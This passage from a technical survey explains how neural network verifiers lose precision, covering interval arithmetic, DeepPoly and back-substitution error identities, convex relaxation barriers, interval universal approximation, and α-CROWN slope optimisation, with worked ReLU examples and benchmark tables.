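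Training can greatly change how a local error affects the output. The following figures are for a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Certified accuracy is the percentage of images for which a verifier proved that the network predicts the correct class throughout the input region.

| Training method | Use of intervals in training | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 | Tightness, ε = 8/255 |
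|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | none (trains on attacks) | 0.001 | – | 0.007 |
| COLT | none (uses other bounds) | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 |
| IBP-R | weak regulariser | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 |
| SABR | small boxes inside the region | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 |
| IBP | the whole region | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 |

On the PGD network at 2/255, interval bounds are about a thousand times too wide. IBP training almost removes the wrapping effect, but it lowers ordinary accuracy at 2/255 from 81.2% to 63.0%. A proof does not require high tightness. The network with the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 has a tightness of 0.033, so a verifier that used only intervals would do badly on it.

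Mao and colleagues compute these values locally, for an infinitely small box around each input, where every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. They do this because the smallest box for a ReLU network is otherwise too hard to compute. On a small MNIST network, they compared the local value with an exact one from mixed-integer programming, and the error was at most 0.5% for perturbations up to 0.05 and 2.2% at 0.1. They note that only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the settings researchers usually study. The approximation is harder to trust on networks like the normally trained one that Lyu and colleagues tested, where more than 95% of neurons were unstable.

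When Mao and colleagues trained networks of 3 to 13 layers with intervals, tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again. The proportion of training images that intervals could certify peaked at seven layers. They attribute its later decline to regularisation, because keeping the boxes small in a very deep network restricts the weights so much that accuracy suffers. Widening a seven-layer network up to 16-fold lowered tightness only gradually, and the certified proportion kept rising.

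*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) reports the width u − l for the neurons in each layer of a deep, narrow network. With interval analysis, the widths grow exponentially with depth. Pruning, which removes weights or whole neurons, suppresses this growth. The rule r → |W|r would suggest this effect, because setting a weight to zero removes a nonnegative term from the sums in |W|r.

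Xie and Alanwar measured how looseness changes with input length. They divided the margin that intervals lose per unit of perturbation by the true sensitivity of the margin, which gives a counterpart of 1/τ. In two-layer models whose state updates use only non-negative factors, this ratio was large but did not increase with input length, at least for small perturbations. The recurrence itself adds no wrapping in these models, and the loss comes from computing the factors at each step.

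### Wider bounds, more unstable neurons

Intervals lose precision only at affine layers. Zonotopes and back-substitution lose it only at unstable ReLUs, but their error can still grow with depth because each ReLU's relaxation depends on pre-activation bounds that earlier relaxations have loosened.

The largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is −lu/(u − l). Raising u increases this gap at the rate l²/(u − l)², and lowering l increases it at the rate u²/(u − l)². Both rates are positive for an unstable neuron, so widening the interval always increases the gap. Doubling both bounds doubles it. A stable neuron has no gap until its interval crosses zero.

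This happens, for example, when one more neuron, with pre-activation v = 2.5 − x₂₁ − x₂₂, is attached to the first ReLU layer of the four-ReLU network. The sum x₂₁ + x₂₂ ranges over [0, 2], so v is never below 0.5 and the neuron is always active. But DeepPoly can only prove that the sum is at most 3, and interval analysis can only prove that it is at most 4.

| Source of the bounds on v | Bounds | Largest gap of the upper line |
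|---|---|---|
| True range | [0.5, 2.5] | 0 |
| DeepPoly | [−0.5, 2.5] | 0.42 |
| Intervals | [−1.5, 2.5] | 0.94 |

A neuron that is really linear on the whole box now has a relaxation error, which comes entirely from the previous layer. Its loose output then widens the bounds of the layers after it. The interval row also matters in practice, because methods such as CROWN-IBP take their hidden-layer bounds from intervals.

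*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of looseness in linear bounds. Geometric loss arises when the verifier replaces the set of possible pre-activations with a larger, simpler one. Functional loss arises when the linear bound over that simpler set is not the best available. The extra range of v is geometric loss. The failure at x₄₂ was functional loss, because DeepPoly had the correct interval but chose the wrong line.

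Chiu and colleagues study perturbations limited in Euclidean distance, so the input region is a ball. The corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, so geometric loss can begin at the first layer. When they compared methods over a range of perturbation sizes, the bounds were fairly close together for small perturbations, but as the perturbations grew, those of α-CROWN fell much faster than those of their method, which keeps more of the set's shape. They note that the number of unstable neurons grows rapidly with the perturbation and that the linear relaxations become looser, which also makes branch and bound less effective.

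Conversely, tighter pre-activation bounds can make a neuron stable, and *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) points out that each neuron stabilised this way halves the worst-case number of activation patterns. It can therefore be worth using a lot of computation to tighten the early bounds. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) proposes a computationally intensive layer-by-layer tightening that a verifier runs once, before any splitting. The resulting bounds remain valid in every subproblem, since each subproblem covers only part of the original region.

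### An exact account of the error

For back-substitution it is possible to say exactly how much each neuron contributes to the final error. Take any input x, and keep the pre-activation bounds and the slopes fixed. Let m(x) be the true margin and L(x) the linear lower bound on it. Then

m(x) − L(x) = sum over unstable neurons of |A| · g(z).

Here A is the neuron's output coefficient, the number multiplying its output when back-substitution reaches the neuron, and z is the pre-activation that the real network computes at x. Back-substitution replaces the neuron's output with the lower line if A is positive and the upper line if A is negative. The relaxation gap g(z) is the distance between that line and the true output.

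To prove this, suppose the network has n ReLU layers, with zₖ = Wₖyₖ₋₁ + bₖ, yₖ = ReLU(zₖ) and y₀ = x. When back-substitution reaches layer k, the expression is Eₖ = Aₖyₖ + dₖ, where Aₖ contains the coefficients of that layer's outputs and dₖ is a constant. Let Eₖ(x) be its value when yₖ is computed by the real network at x. Back-substitution starts with Eₙ(x), which is the true margin m(x), and ends with E₀(x), which depends only on the input and is L(x).

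The step from Eₖ to Eₖ₋₁ has two parts. It replaces each output y in the layer by a line sz + t, and then it replaces z by its definition in terms of yₖ₋₁. The second part is an equality and changes nothing. Therefore

Eₖ(x) − Eₖ₋₁(x) = sum over layer k of A · (y − (sz + t)).

If A is positive, the line is the lower one, so the bracket equals the gap g(z) and the term is |A|g(z). If A is negative, the line is the upper one, so the bracket equals −g(z) and the term is again |A|g(z) because the two minus signs cancel. A stable neuron has no gap, so it contributes nothing.

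Adding these equations for all the layers makes every intermediate expression cancel:

(Eₙ − Eₙ₋₁) + (Eₙ₋₁ − Eₙ₋₂) + ⋯ + (E₁ − E₀) = Eₙ − E₀ = m(x) − L(x).

No term in the sum is negative, so this also proves that L(x) is a sound lower bound on m(x). Since L(x) is m(x) minus the total error, the bound proves m ≥ 0 on the box exactly when the total error at every input is no larger than the margin m(x) there.

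In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) prove a closely related identity for networks with polynomial activation functions. They use parallel lower and upper lines at each neuron, so the lower and upper bounds on the output have the same slopes. The distance between the output bounds is then the sum, over all neurons, of |A| times the vertical distance between the neuron's two lines, and it is the same at every input. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) also derives that this distance doesn't depend on the input when the lines are parallel. DeepPoly's lines are usually not parallel, so its error varies from input to input.

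For networks with one hidden layer, *Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (2021) bounds the worst-case relaxation error without reference to a particular input. The bound is a sum over neurons, where each term is the absolute value of the neuron's output weight times the largest possible distance between its relaxed and true outputs. The relaxed and true optima may lie at different inputs, so a term in this sum can be much larger than the gap at any single input.

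The identity also shows why back-substitution avoids much of the wrapping effect. Back-substitution computes each layer's coefficients from those of the next layer by multiplying by the slopes of the chosen lines and then by the weights, keeping all signs. An early neuron's A is therefore a sum over all paths from that neuron to the margin, and paths of opposite sign cancel before the absolute value is taken. Suppose an error of δ arises in both coordinates after the first of ten 45-degree rotations. Interval arithmetic multiplies the error by √2 at each of the remaining nine rotations, which gives about 22.6δ. Back-substitution combines those nine into one 45-degree rotation, which gives at most √2δ. Errors from different neurons never cancel, however, because every term in the identity is positive or zero.

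### The four-ReLU network at four inputs

When DeepPoly back-substitutes the margin x₅₂ − x₅₁ of the four-ReLU network, the output coefficients are 2 at x₄₂, 0 at x₄₁, −1 at x₂₁ and 2 at x₂₂. It therefore uses the upper line at x₂₁ and the lower lines at x₂₂ and x₄₂, and the final bound is

L(x) = −0.5x₀₁ + 0.5x₀₂ − 1.

At the input (1, −1) this equals −2, and the true margin is 0. The difference of 2 equals the gap of 1 at x₄₂ times the coefficient 2, so the identity agrees with the earlier hand calculation.

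The same calculation gives quite different results at other inputs.

| Input | True margin | Lower bound | Share of x₂₁ | Share of x₂₂ | Share of x₄₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total error is largest at (1, 1), where x₂₂ accounts for most of it and x₄₂ for none. But the margin there is 4, so the bound is lower at (1, −1), where the error is only 2. Ranking the neurons by their shares of the error at (1, 1) would put x₂₂ first, but refining it would not change the lowest bound.

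These differences arise because the gap between each line and the ReLU depends on z. An upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0 and exact at both ends of the interval. A lower line αz is exact at z = 0, and its gap is −αz for negative z and (1 − α)z for positive z. A neuron with a wide interval and a large coefficient can therefore have a share of zero at the input that matters.

### What refining a neuron changes

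A neuron's share is its part of the current error. It may differ from the improvement that refining the neuron would bring, because the identity holds only while all the bounds and lines stay fixed, and refinement changes them. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) makes explicit that the replacement at each layer depends on both the coefficients from later layers and the intervals [l, u].

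Refining a late neuron changes the coefficients of earlier ones, so it can remove error that comes from them. At (0, 0) in the table, x₂₁ accounts for the whole error of 1 and x₄₂ for none. But if the verifier changes the lower slope at x₄₂ from 1 to 0, x₃₂ drops out of the expression, both earlier neurons get a coefficient of 0, and the bound rises from −1 to 0, which removes all of the error at this input.

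With zonotope lines, this happens even at the input where the bound is lowest. The lower lines have slope 4/7 at x₄₂ and ½ in the first ReLU layer, and the bound reaches its minimum of −12/7 at (−1, −1). There x₃₂ = 0, so the lower line at x₄₂ is exact and its share is zero. The shares of x₂₁ and x₂₂ are 4/7 and 8/7, which account for the full 12/7. Yet the simplest repair is to use the lower line y ≥ 0 at x₄₂, which proves the property.

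Refining an early neuron also tightens the pre-activation bounds of later ones. Suppose the margin is 3 − ReLU(v), with v = 2.5 − x₂₁ − x₂₂ as before. DeepPoly's bounds of [−0.5, 2.5] on v give the upper line (5/6)(v + 0.5), and the lower lines at x₂₁ and x₂₂ are 0, so the lower bound on the margin is 0.5 at every input. At the input (1, 0), the true margin is 2.5, so the error is 2. x₂₁ and x₂₂ contribute 5/6 each, and ReLU(v) contributes 1/3.

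Suppose the verifier splits x₂₁ and x₂₂. In the case where both are active, which contains this input, v equals 2.5 − 2x₀₁ and is at least 0.5. The new neuron is therefore stable and its error vanishes too, although the verifier never split it. The bound at (1, 0) improves by the full 2, while the shares of the two split neurons add up to only 5/3. The difference can be much larger in a deep network, where an early neuron affects the bounds of many layers.

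A neuron's share of the error also doesn't show what kind of refinement would remove it. For the earlier query x₂₁ + x₂₂ ≤ 2, the identity assigns half of the error at (1, 0) to each neuron. It has no separate term for the relation between them, but relaxing the two neurons jointly would remove the error without any splitting.

The product |A| · g(z) nevertheless takes little compute, since back-substitution has already produced the coefficients and the lines, and several methods for choosing which neuron to split use it or a variant of it. Albool and Shoukry rank neurons by ¾ of their share, because halving the input interval of a smooth activation function removes about ¾ of the distance between its lines. For a ReLU, splitting the interval at zero removes the gap in both parts, but splitting it anywhere else leaves one part unstable. For example, splitting [−2, 2] at 1 makes the bounds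 exact on [1, 2] but only reduces the largest gap from 1 to ⅔ on [−2, 1].

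## Theorems on what convex relaxations cannot capture

A poor choice of line caused the failure at x₄₂ in the four-ReLU network, and a better line repaired it. Some losses remain under every choice of line, and a few remain even if the verifier relaxes whole layers at once. The theorems proving this apply either to a given network or to all networks that compute a given function exactly. They are compatible with other theorems, which guarantee that any continuous function can be closely approximated by a network that even interval analysis can verify.

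### Complete abstractions

Let α(c) be the tightest description of a set c that an abstraction offers, such as the smallest box around it. (This α is unrelated to the lower slope.) The best possible transformer for an operation f takes a description a, applies f to every point of γ(a), and returns the tightest description of the result. In symbols, fᴬ(a) = α(f(γ(a))). The abstraction is complete for f if, for every set c,

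α(f(c)) = fᴬ(α(c)).

In *Generalizing the Paige-Tarjan Algorithm by Abstract Interpretation*, an abstraction is complete for an operation when approximating the input first loses no precision. This differs from the completeness of a verifier.

*Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* uses the example of an abstraction that records only the sign of an integer. This abstraction is complete for multiplication, because the signs of two factors determine the sign of their product, but not for addition. For example, 3 + (−1) is positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number can have any sign.

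If an abstraction is complete for both f and g, it is also complete for f followed by g:

α(g(f(c))) = gᴬ(α(f(c))) = gᴬ(fᴬ(α(c))).

According to *Elusive but Coverable* (2026), completeness guarantees that a verifier raises no false alarms about true properties. Without it, a chain of steps that are each the best possible can still give an imprecise result, as it did for the box under repeated 45-degree rotations.

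Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari point out in *Making Abstract Domains Condensing* that completeness depends only on the abstraction, so a richer abstraction can restore it but a better transformer cannot. Under a continuity condition, the abstraction has a least refinement, called the complete shell, that is complete for a given set of operations.

Intervals are complete for ReLU layers, meaning they lose no precision there, but not for affine maps. Making them complete for affine maps too would require recording the range of every weighted sum of the variables. Together, these ranges determine the convex hull of the original set, the smallest convex set containing it.

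Convex hulls are complete for affine maps but not for ReLU layers. For example, a ReLU layer maps the points (−1, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the coordinates sum to 1 everywhere on the segment between these two images. But the hull of the original points contains (0, 0), which the ReLU layer maps to itself, and its coordinates sum to 0.

No approximate abstraction is complete for all ReLU networks, however much it is refined. For any point p in the plane, a small ReLU network computes |u₁ − p₁| + |u₂ − p₂|, whose minimum over a closed set is 0 only if the set contains p. An abstraction that got all these minima right would have to record exactly which points belong to the set. The remaining questions are how much precision each kind of abstraction loses and on which networks.

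### The maximum of two numbers

One ReLU is enough to compute the larger of two numbers:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

On the square [0, 1]², the pre-activation x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper line is half the pre-activation plus ½. This gives

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₂ + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5.

The true maximum is 1, but the bound reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), where the pre-activation is 0 and the upper line is furthest from the ReLU. Tuning the relaxation can't tighten this bound because the pre-activation bounds are exact, the upper line is the lowest one that stays above the ReLU on [−1, 1], and the lower line isn't used in the calculation.

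Splitting the ReLU removes the error. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is x₂ + (x₁ − x₂) = x₁, which is at most 1. Otherwise the output is x₂, which is also at most 1.

Rewriting the function doesn't help. The larger of two numbers is also their average plus half the distance between them, which takes two ReLUs:

max(x₁, x₂) = 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

The two upper lines have opposite slopes and add up to a constant, so the bound is again 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5.

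Relaxing the ReLU jointly with both inputs, instead of with their difference alone, does help. Both 0 and x₁ − x₂ are at most 1 − x₂ on the square, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. The triangle relaxation cannot contain this constraint because it relates the ReLU's output only to its pre-activation.

### The single-neuron barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers all approximate the same optimisation problem. That problem minimises the margin subject to the network's affine equations, with each activation function replaced by a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. For ReLU networks, the tightest version is a linear program with a triangle relaxation at every neuron. Interval analysis, DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN all solve looser versions, so none of them can give a tighter bound than its optimum, whatever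 slopes they use.

Other verifiers work with the dual problem. They replace the network's equations with linear penalties for violating them, which gives a valid lower bound for any penalty weights. Some start from the relaxed problem and others from the original one with true ReLUs. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound is the same in both cases and equals the optimum of the linear program.

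Linear penalties split the problem into one piece per neuron, and each piece minimises a linear function of the pair (z, ReLU(z)). A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the curve's convex hull. For an unstable ReLU that hull is the triangle, so using the true function gives no tighter bound than the triangle relaxation.

These theorems prove that the methods' precision is limited, but not by how much. To measure this limit, Salman and colleagues computed the optimum on real classifiers by solving linear programs, first for the pre-activation bounds of every hidden neuron and then for every margin. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Robust error is the percentage of test images for which the network gives a wrong class somewhere in the input region.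 The exact solver had a time limit of one hour, so it gives only a range for some networks.

| Training | ε | Robust error, exact solver | Upper bound, optimal triangle relaxation | Upper bound, fast dual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacks | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With relaxation bounds | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
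| With relaxation bounds | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

On the network trained on attacks, solving the relaxation optimally lowers the bound by about 10 points. But the exact solver proved robustness for at least 27% of the test images on which the optimal relaxation failed, and no choice of lines could have produced those proofs. The gap nearly disappears on networks trained with relaxation bounds, so how much precision is lost depends strongly on the network.

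Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest successful attack they found with the largest radius they could certify, on ten images from each dataset. For normally trained and attack-trained MNIST networks, the attack radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. This comparison is weaker evidence than the table because smaller attacks may exist.

The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat each ReLU as a function of its own pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes one ReLU together with the inputs of the affine function that feeds it, as in the constraint ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Without grouping neurons, a fast propagation method based on this relaxation outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. The theorems also do not cover semidefinite relaxations or branch and bound.

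### A network that intervals can verify

Training can nearly close the gap, and Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that a suitable network always exists, even for plain interval analysis. Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and let δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network n such that, for every box B in the region, interval analysis of n on B gives the range of f on B to within δ at each end.

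The choice of network matters because the bounds from interval analysis depend on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. Baader and colleagues give two networks for the function that falls linearly from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. On [0, 1], interval analysis returns [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range [0, 1] for the other.

The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2 and builds a separate subnetwork for each slice. Each subnetwork adds up bumps, which are functions that equal 1 on a rectangle of a fine grid and drop to 0 before the next grid points. It then clips the sum at 1 with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − v). The clip limits the error of interval analysis on each slice to the slice's height. Interval analysis computes slices well below all the values of f on the box as exactly full, and slices well above them as exactly empty.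 At most two slices cause an error at each end of the interval, so the error at each end is at most δ.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem to most activation functions in use, including the sigmoid and tanh. It also showed that the theorem doesn't lead to a practical method, because the construction is exponential in the size of the domain and no efficient one can exist under a standard assumption of complexity theory. If a fast procedure could turn any network into an equivalent that intervals analyse well, one run of interval analysis would give the original network's output range. But for a network with outputs in [0, 1], finding that range to within any fixed error below ½ is harder than NP-complete problems under the same assumption. Baader and colleagues also stress that their result concerns existence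 and gives no training method.

### Three points that intervals cannot fully verify

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict this. Their example requires a network's output to be negative around the inputs −2 and 2 and positive around 0. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier is robust at every radius below 1. ReLU networks with this robustness exist, but for each of them, interval analysis fails to verify it at some radius below 1.

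A perfect classifier's output is continuous, so it must pass through 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove, by induction over the network's operations, that if a network takes the same value at several inputs, interval analysis gives an output range containing that value for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs. Here the value is 0 and the inputs are −1 and 1, so the range computed for some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) contains 0. Enlarging the interval never shrinks the computed range, so the proof fails at some radius below 1.

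The simplest network for the task computes 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). On [−r, r], each ReLU ranges over [0, r], so interval analysis gives a lower bound of 1 − 2r, while the true minimum is 1 − r. The analysis subtracts the largest value of both ReLUs, although at most one is positive at any input. It can therefore only prove radii below ½.

A different network does much better:

1 − 10 ReLU(x − 0.9) − 10 ReLU(−x − 0.9).

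Both ReLUs are inactive on [−0.9, 0.9], so the analysis is exact there. For r above 0.9, the true minimum is 10 − 10r, which is positive up to r = 1, but the computed lower bound is 19 − 20r, which is positive only up to r = 0.95. Moving the two bends closer to −1 and 1 narrows the range of radii where the analysis cannot prove the output positive, but never eliminates it.

The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility theorem concerns perfect analysis of one network, while the universal theorem allows a small error δ and lets the network depend on it. The universal theorem implies that for each radius below 1 there is a network that interval analysis can verify at that radius. No single network works for all these radii, because δ must shrink to zero as the radius approaches 1, and the network has to change with it.

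Depth also affects what interval analysis can verify. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels, and networks with one hidden layer whose outputs at these points are exactly 1 and −1. For any radius r up to 1, interval analysis cannot verify any such network on ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 or more points. At r = ½, nine points are already too many. In a single layer, a ReLU that becomes active to the left of a point stays active for every point further right, so it adds to the error at all of them. Later layers can clip these contributions, as in the construction by Baader and colleagues.

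### Exact encodings under tighter relaxations

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* applies the strict standard to tighter relaxations. It counts an analysis of a network as precise if it gives the exact minimum and maximum on every input box. It considers continuous piecewise linear functions, the functions that ReLU networks can compute exactly. The table shows for which classes every function has at least one network with a precise analysis. DeepPoly here either always uses slope 0 or always uses slope 1.

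| Functions of one input | Intervals | DeepPoly | Triangle | All ReLUs of a layer jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Convex | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Any piecewise linear | no | open | open | yes |

Intervals can bound a monotone function exactly because it is a sum of steps that all rise in the same direction. Every step is smallest at the left end of the box and largest at the right end, so adding the steps' extremes gives the true extremes of the function. For |x|, the parts move in opposite directions, as in the three-point example.

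The triangle relaxation works for convex functions because the upper line of a ReLU is exact at both ends of the ReLU's input interval. When the network has one input, these ends correspond to the two ends of the input box for every unstable ReLU. A sum of upper lines with positive weights is therefore exact at both ends of the box, and a convex function always has its maximum at one of them.

This argument fails with two inputs. On the square [0, 1]², x₁ − x₂ reaches the ends of its interval only at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the corner (1, 1) it is 0, where the upper line is farthest above the ReLU. The paper proves that no finite ReLU network that computes max(x₁, x₂) can be analyzed precisely with the triangle relaxation.

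The proof starts with an arbitrary network for the maximum. Because the network has finitely many linear pieces, some point on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ has a small neighbourhood in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal. Inside this neighbourhood, the proof replaces the whole network, layer by layer, with a linear term plus one multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂), without making the triangle analysis looser. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On a square of side s centred on the diagonal, the triangle analysis gives this function an upper bound that is too high by s/2.

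The condition "every input box" matters in this theorem because the analysis can be exact on one box but not on another. Let v = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and clip it so that the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − v). On [0, 1]², the output still equals max(x₁, x₂), and the triangle analysis gives an upper bound of exactly 1 because a ReLU is never negative. On the smaller square [0, ½]², the clip has no effect, and the upper bound is 0.75 although the true maximum is 0.5. Such a clip is of no use to a verifier, because adding it requires the bound that the verifier is meant to compute.

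The theorem is also consistent with universal approximation. Triangle bounds are at least as tight as interval bounds, so some networks arbitrarily close to the maximum function have triangle bounds arbitrarily close to exact. Each of these networks differs slightly from the maximum or has slightly inexact bounds.

### Relaxing a whole layer at once

Practical multi-neuron verifiers relax small groups of ReLUs together. Mao, Zhang and Vechev study the ideal case in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, where the verifier takes the convex hull of each entire layer's joint inputs and outputs. They prove that even this relaxation's error can be arbitrarily large, and they checked their proofs in the Lean proof assistant.

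Their construction needs only one input, x in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x), and later layers compute

T(2|u₁ − 1| + |2u₂ − 1|),

where T is any positive number. As x increases from −1 to 1, the pair (u₁, u₂) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then in another straight line to (2, 1). The output is never below T on this path. But any convex set that contains the path also contains (1, 0.5), the midpoint of its two ends, and there the output is 0. The relaxation of the later layers cannot exclude this point, because a layerwise relaxation relates only neighbouring layers and must allow every value it received from the layer before. So the best lower bound is at most 0 when the true minimum is T.

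This is the simplest example of how convex hulls are incomplete for ReLU layers. The later layers are sensitive to a point that is in the hull but not in the set. Since T can be any number, no bound on the error holds for all networks. Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove the same for the error relative to the width of the true output range.

A relaxation that covers several layers jointly could exclude the point. But inserting enough layers that pass their input on unchanged separates the two parts of the network again. Mao, Zhang and Vechev use this padding to prove that the error is still unbounded for relaxations that cover any fixed fraction less than 1 of the layers. They extend this result to the sigmoid and tanh, and call it the universal convex barrier. A relaxation of all the layers together is always exact, but computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

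Splitting once on the sign of x removes the error in their example, however large T is. The pair (u₁, u₂) lies on one line segment when x ≥ 0 and on another when x < 0. Each segment is convex, so taking its convex hull adds no points, and even the triangle relaxation then gives the exact minimum T in both cases.

### When a multi-neuron relaxation is exact

More generally, the full layerwise relaxation gives exact bounds whenever the set of values the network can reach at each layer is convex. If any of these sets is not convex, the verifier can divide the input region into parts on which they all are, and the worst bound over the parts is exact. Some neurons may still be unstable within a part.

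Mao, Zhang and Vechev also prove that every piecewise linear function on a given region can be computed by a network on which this relaxation is exact. Their network clips its output to the function's true minimum m and maximum M. On one fixed box, two successive clips make even interval analysis exact: M − ReLU(M − y) limits the output y to at most M, and a second ReLU then raises the result to at least m. The paper presents its result as something single-neuron relaxations cannot achieve, but this comparison mixes two standards, because the theorem concerns one fixed region while the impossibility result for the maximum requires exact bounds on every box.

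The maximum function gives a fairer comparison. Relaxing the ReLU in x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) jointly with both of the layer's inputs gives exact bounds on every box, since the output is a convex function of the inputs and its largest value is at a corner. No encoding of the maximum achieves this with triangles. The advantage also carries over to larger networks. To find the maximum of d numbers, a network can compare them one at a time:

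y₂ = max(x₁, x₂), y₃ = max(y₂, x₃), and so on up to y_d.

The joint relaxation is exact for this whole network without splitting. Mao, Zhang and Vechev show that branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation can need 2^(d−1) subproblems, because splitting the first ReLU leaves two subproblems that each still involve taking the maximum of d − 1 numbers.

That count is for the worst order of splitting, and a better order avoids the exponential growth. Suppose the verifier has to prove that the maximum is at most 1 on [0, 1]^d, and it splits the last ReLU first. If that ReLU is inactive, the output is x_d, which is at most 1, so that case is proved. If it is active, x_d cancels and the output is y_(d−1), which leaves the same problem with one fewer number. Continuing backwards gives d subproblems. For ten numbers, the verifier needs 10 subproblems if it starts from the last ReLU and 512 if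 it starts from the first, with the same network and the same relaxation.

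## Experiments that remove one source of error at a time

When a verifier fails on a trained network, it has usually lost precision in several ways at once: poorly chosen lines, lost correlation between neurons, loose pre-activation bounds and enclosing sets of the wrong shape. One way to measure each kind of loss is to repair it throughout the network, leave the rest of the analysis unchanged and count how many more properties the verifier can prove. Most researchers who improved verifiers wanted a better tool rather than a measurement, but their comparisons can still serve as experiments if the repair changed only what it was meant to change.

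### Optimised lower slopes

DeepPoly uses its area rule to choose lines for each neuron separately. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, call these lines locally optimal and note that they may not give the tightest bound on the output. The alternative is to optimise the slopes across the whole network together. Back-substitution computes a bound on the property from any choice of slopes, and the verifier searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

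Even with one neuron, a proof can require a lower slope that the area rule never picks. For example, the margin ReLU(z) − ½z with z in [−1, 1] equals ½|z|, so it is never negative. With lower slope α, its linear lower bound is (α − ½)z, which has minimum −|α − ½|. The area rule picks slope 0 or 1, and both give −½. Slope ½ gives 0, which proves that the margin is never negative.

The best slope also depends on the query. In the four-ReLU network, the slope α at x₄₂ gives a lower bound of −α on x₄₂ and of −2(1 − α) on x₄₂ − x₃₂. Neither quantity is ever negative, but proving this requires α = 0 for the first and α = 1 for the second. When there are several properties, Kern and colleagues minimise the sum of their violations. With one shared slope, the sum here is 2 − α, which is smallest at α = 1, so the first query would remain unproved.

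α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, optimises the slopes by gradient steps. It computes the bound, finds how the bound changes with each slope, moves all the slopes a little in the improving direction and clips them to [0, 1]. Every choice in that range is sound, so the search can stop at any time. The upper lines stay fixed, because the line through the graph's endpoints is already the best one.

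If the pre-activation bounds are fixed, the best slopes give the same result as the linear program with a triangle at every neuron, which is the single-neuron barrier. Xu and colleagues point out that α-CROWN can do better than this linear program because it also uses the optimised slopes to recompute the pre-activation bounds. The linear program treats those bounds as constants.

The previous example shows how this happens. Let v = ReLU(z) − ½z be the pre-activation of a second ReLU, and let the margin be v − ReLU(v). The true range of v is [0, ½], so the margin is always 0. With slope 0 at the first ReLU, the verifier computes [−½, ½] for v. The second ReLU then appears unstable, with upper line ½v + ¼, and the linear program gives a minimum margin of −¼. With slope ½ at the first ReLU, the lower bound on v is 0, so the second ReLU is stable and the margin is exactly 0.

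A gain from α-CROWN can therefore come from better lines or from tighter pre-activation bounds. Xu and colleagues plot one case where these two effects can be separated. α-CROWN quickly became tighter than a linear program built from the initial pre-activation bounds. A second linear program, built from the optimised bounds, was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN. Both programs use triangles everywhere, so the difference between them comes only from the pre-activation bounds.

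They also tested the method inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks with 3,172 to 6,244 ReLUs. The table gives average times in seconds, with a limit of one hour per property. The baseline, BaBSR, bounds each subproblem with a linear program.

| Bounding method | Base network, easy | Base network, hard | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs (BaBSR) | 522 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
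| Fixed slopes, many splits in parallel | 587 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
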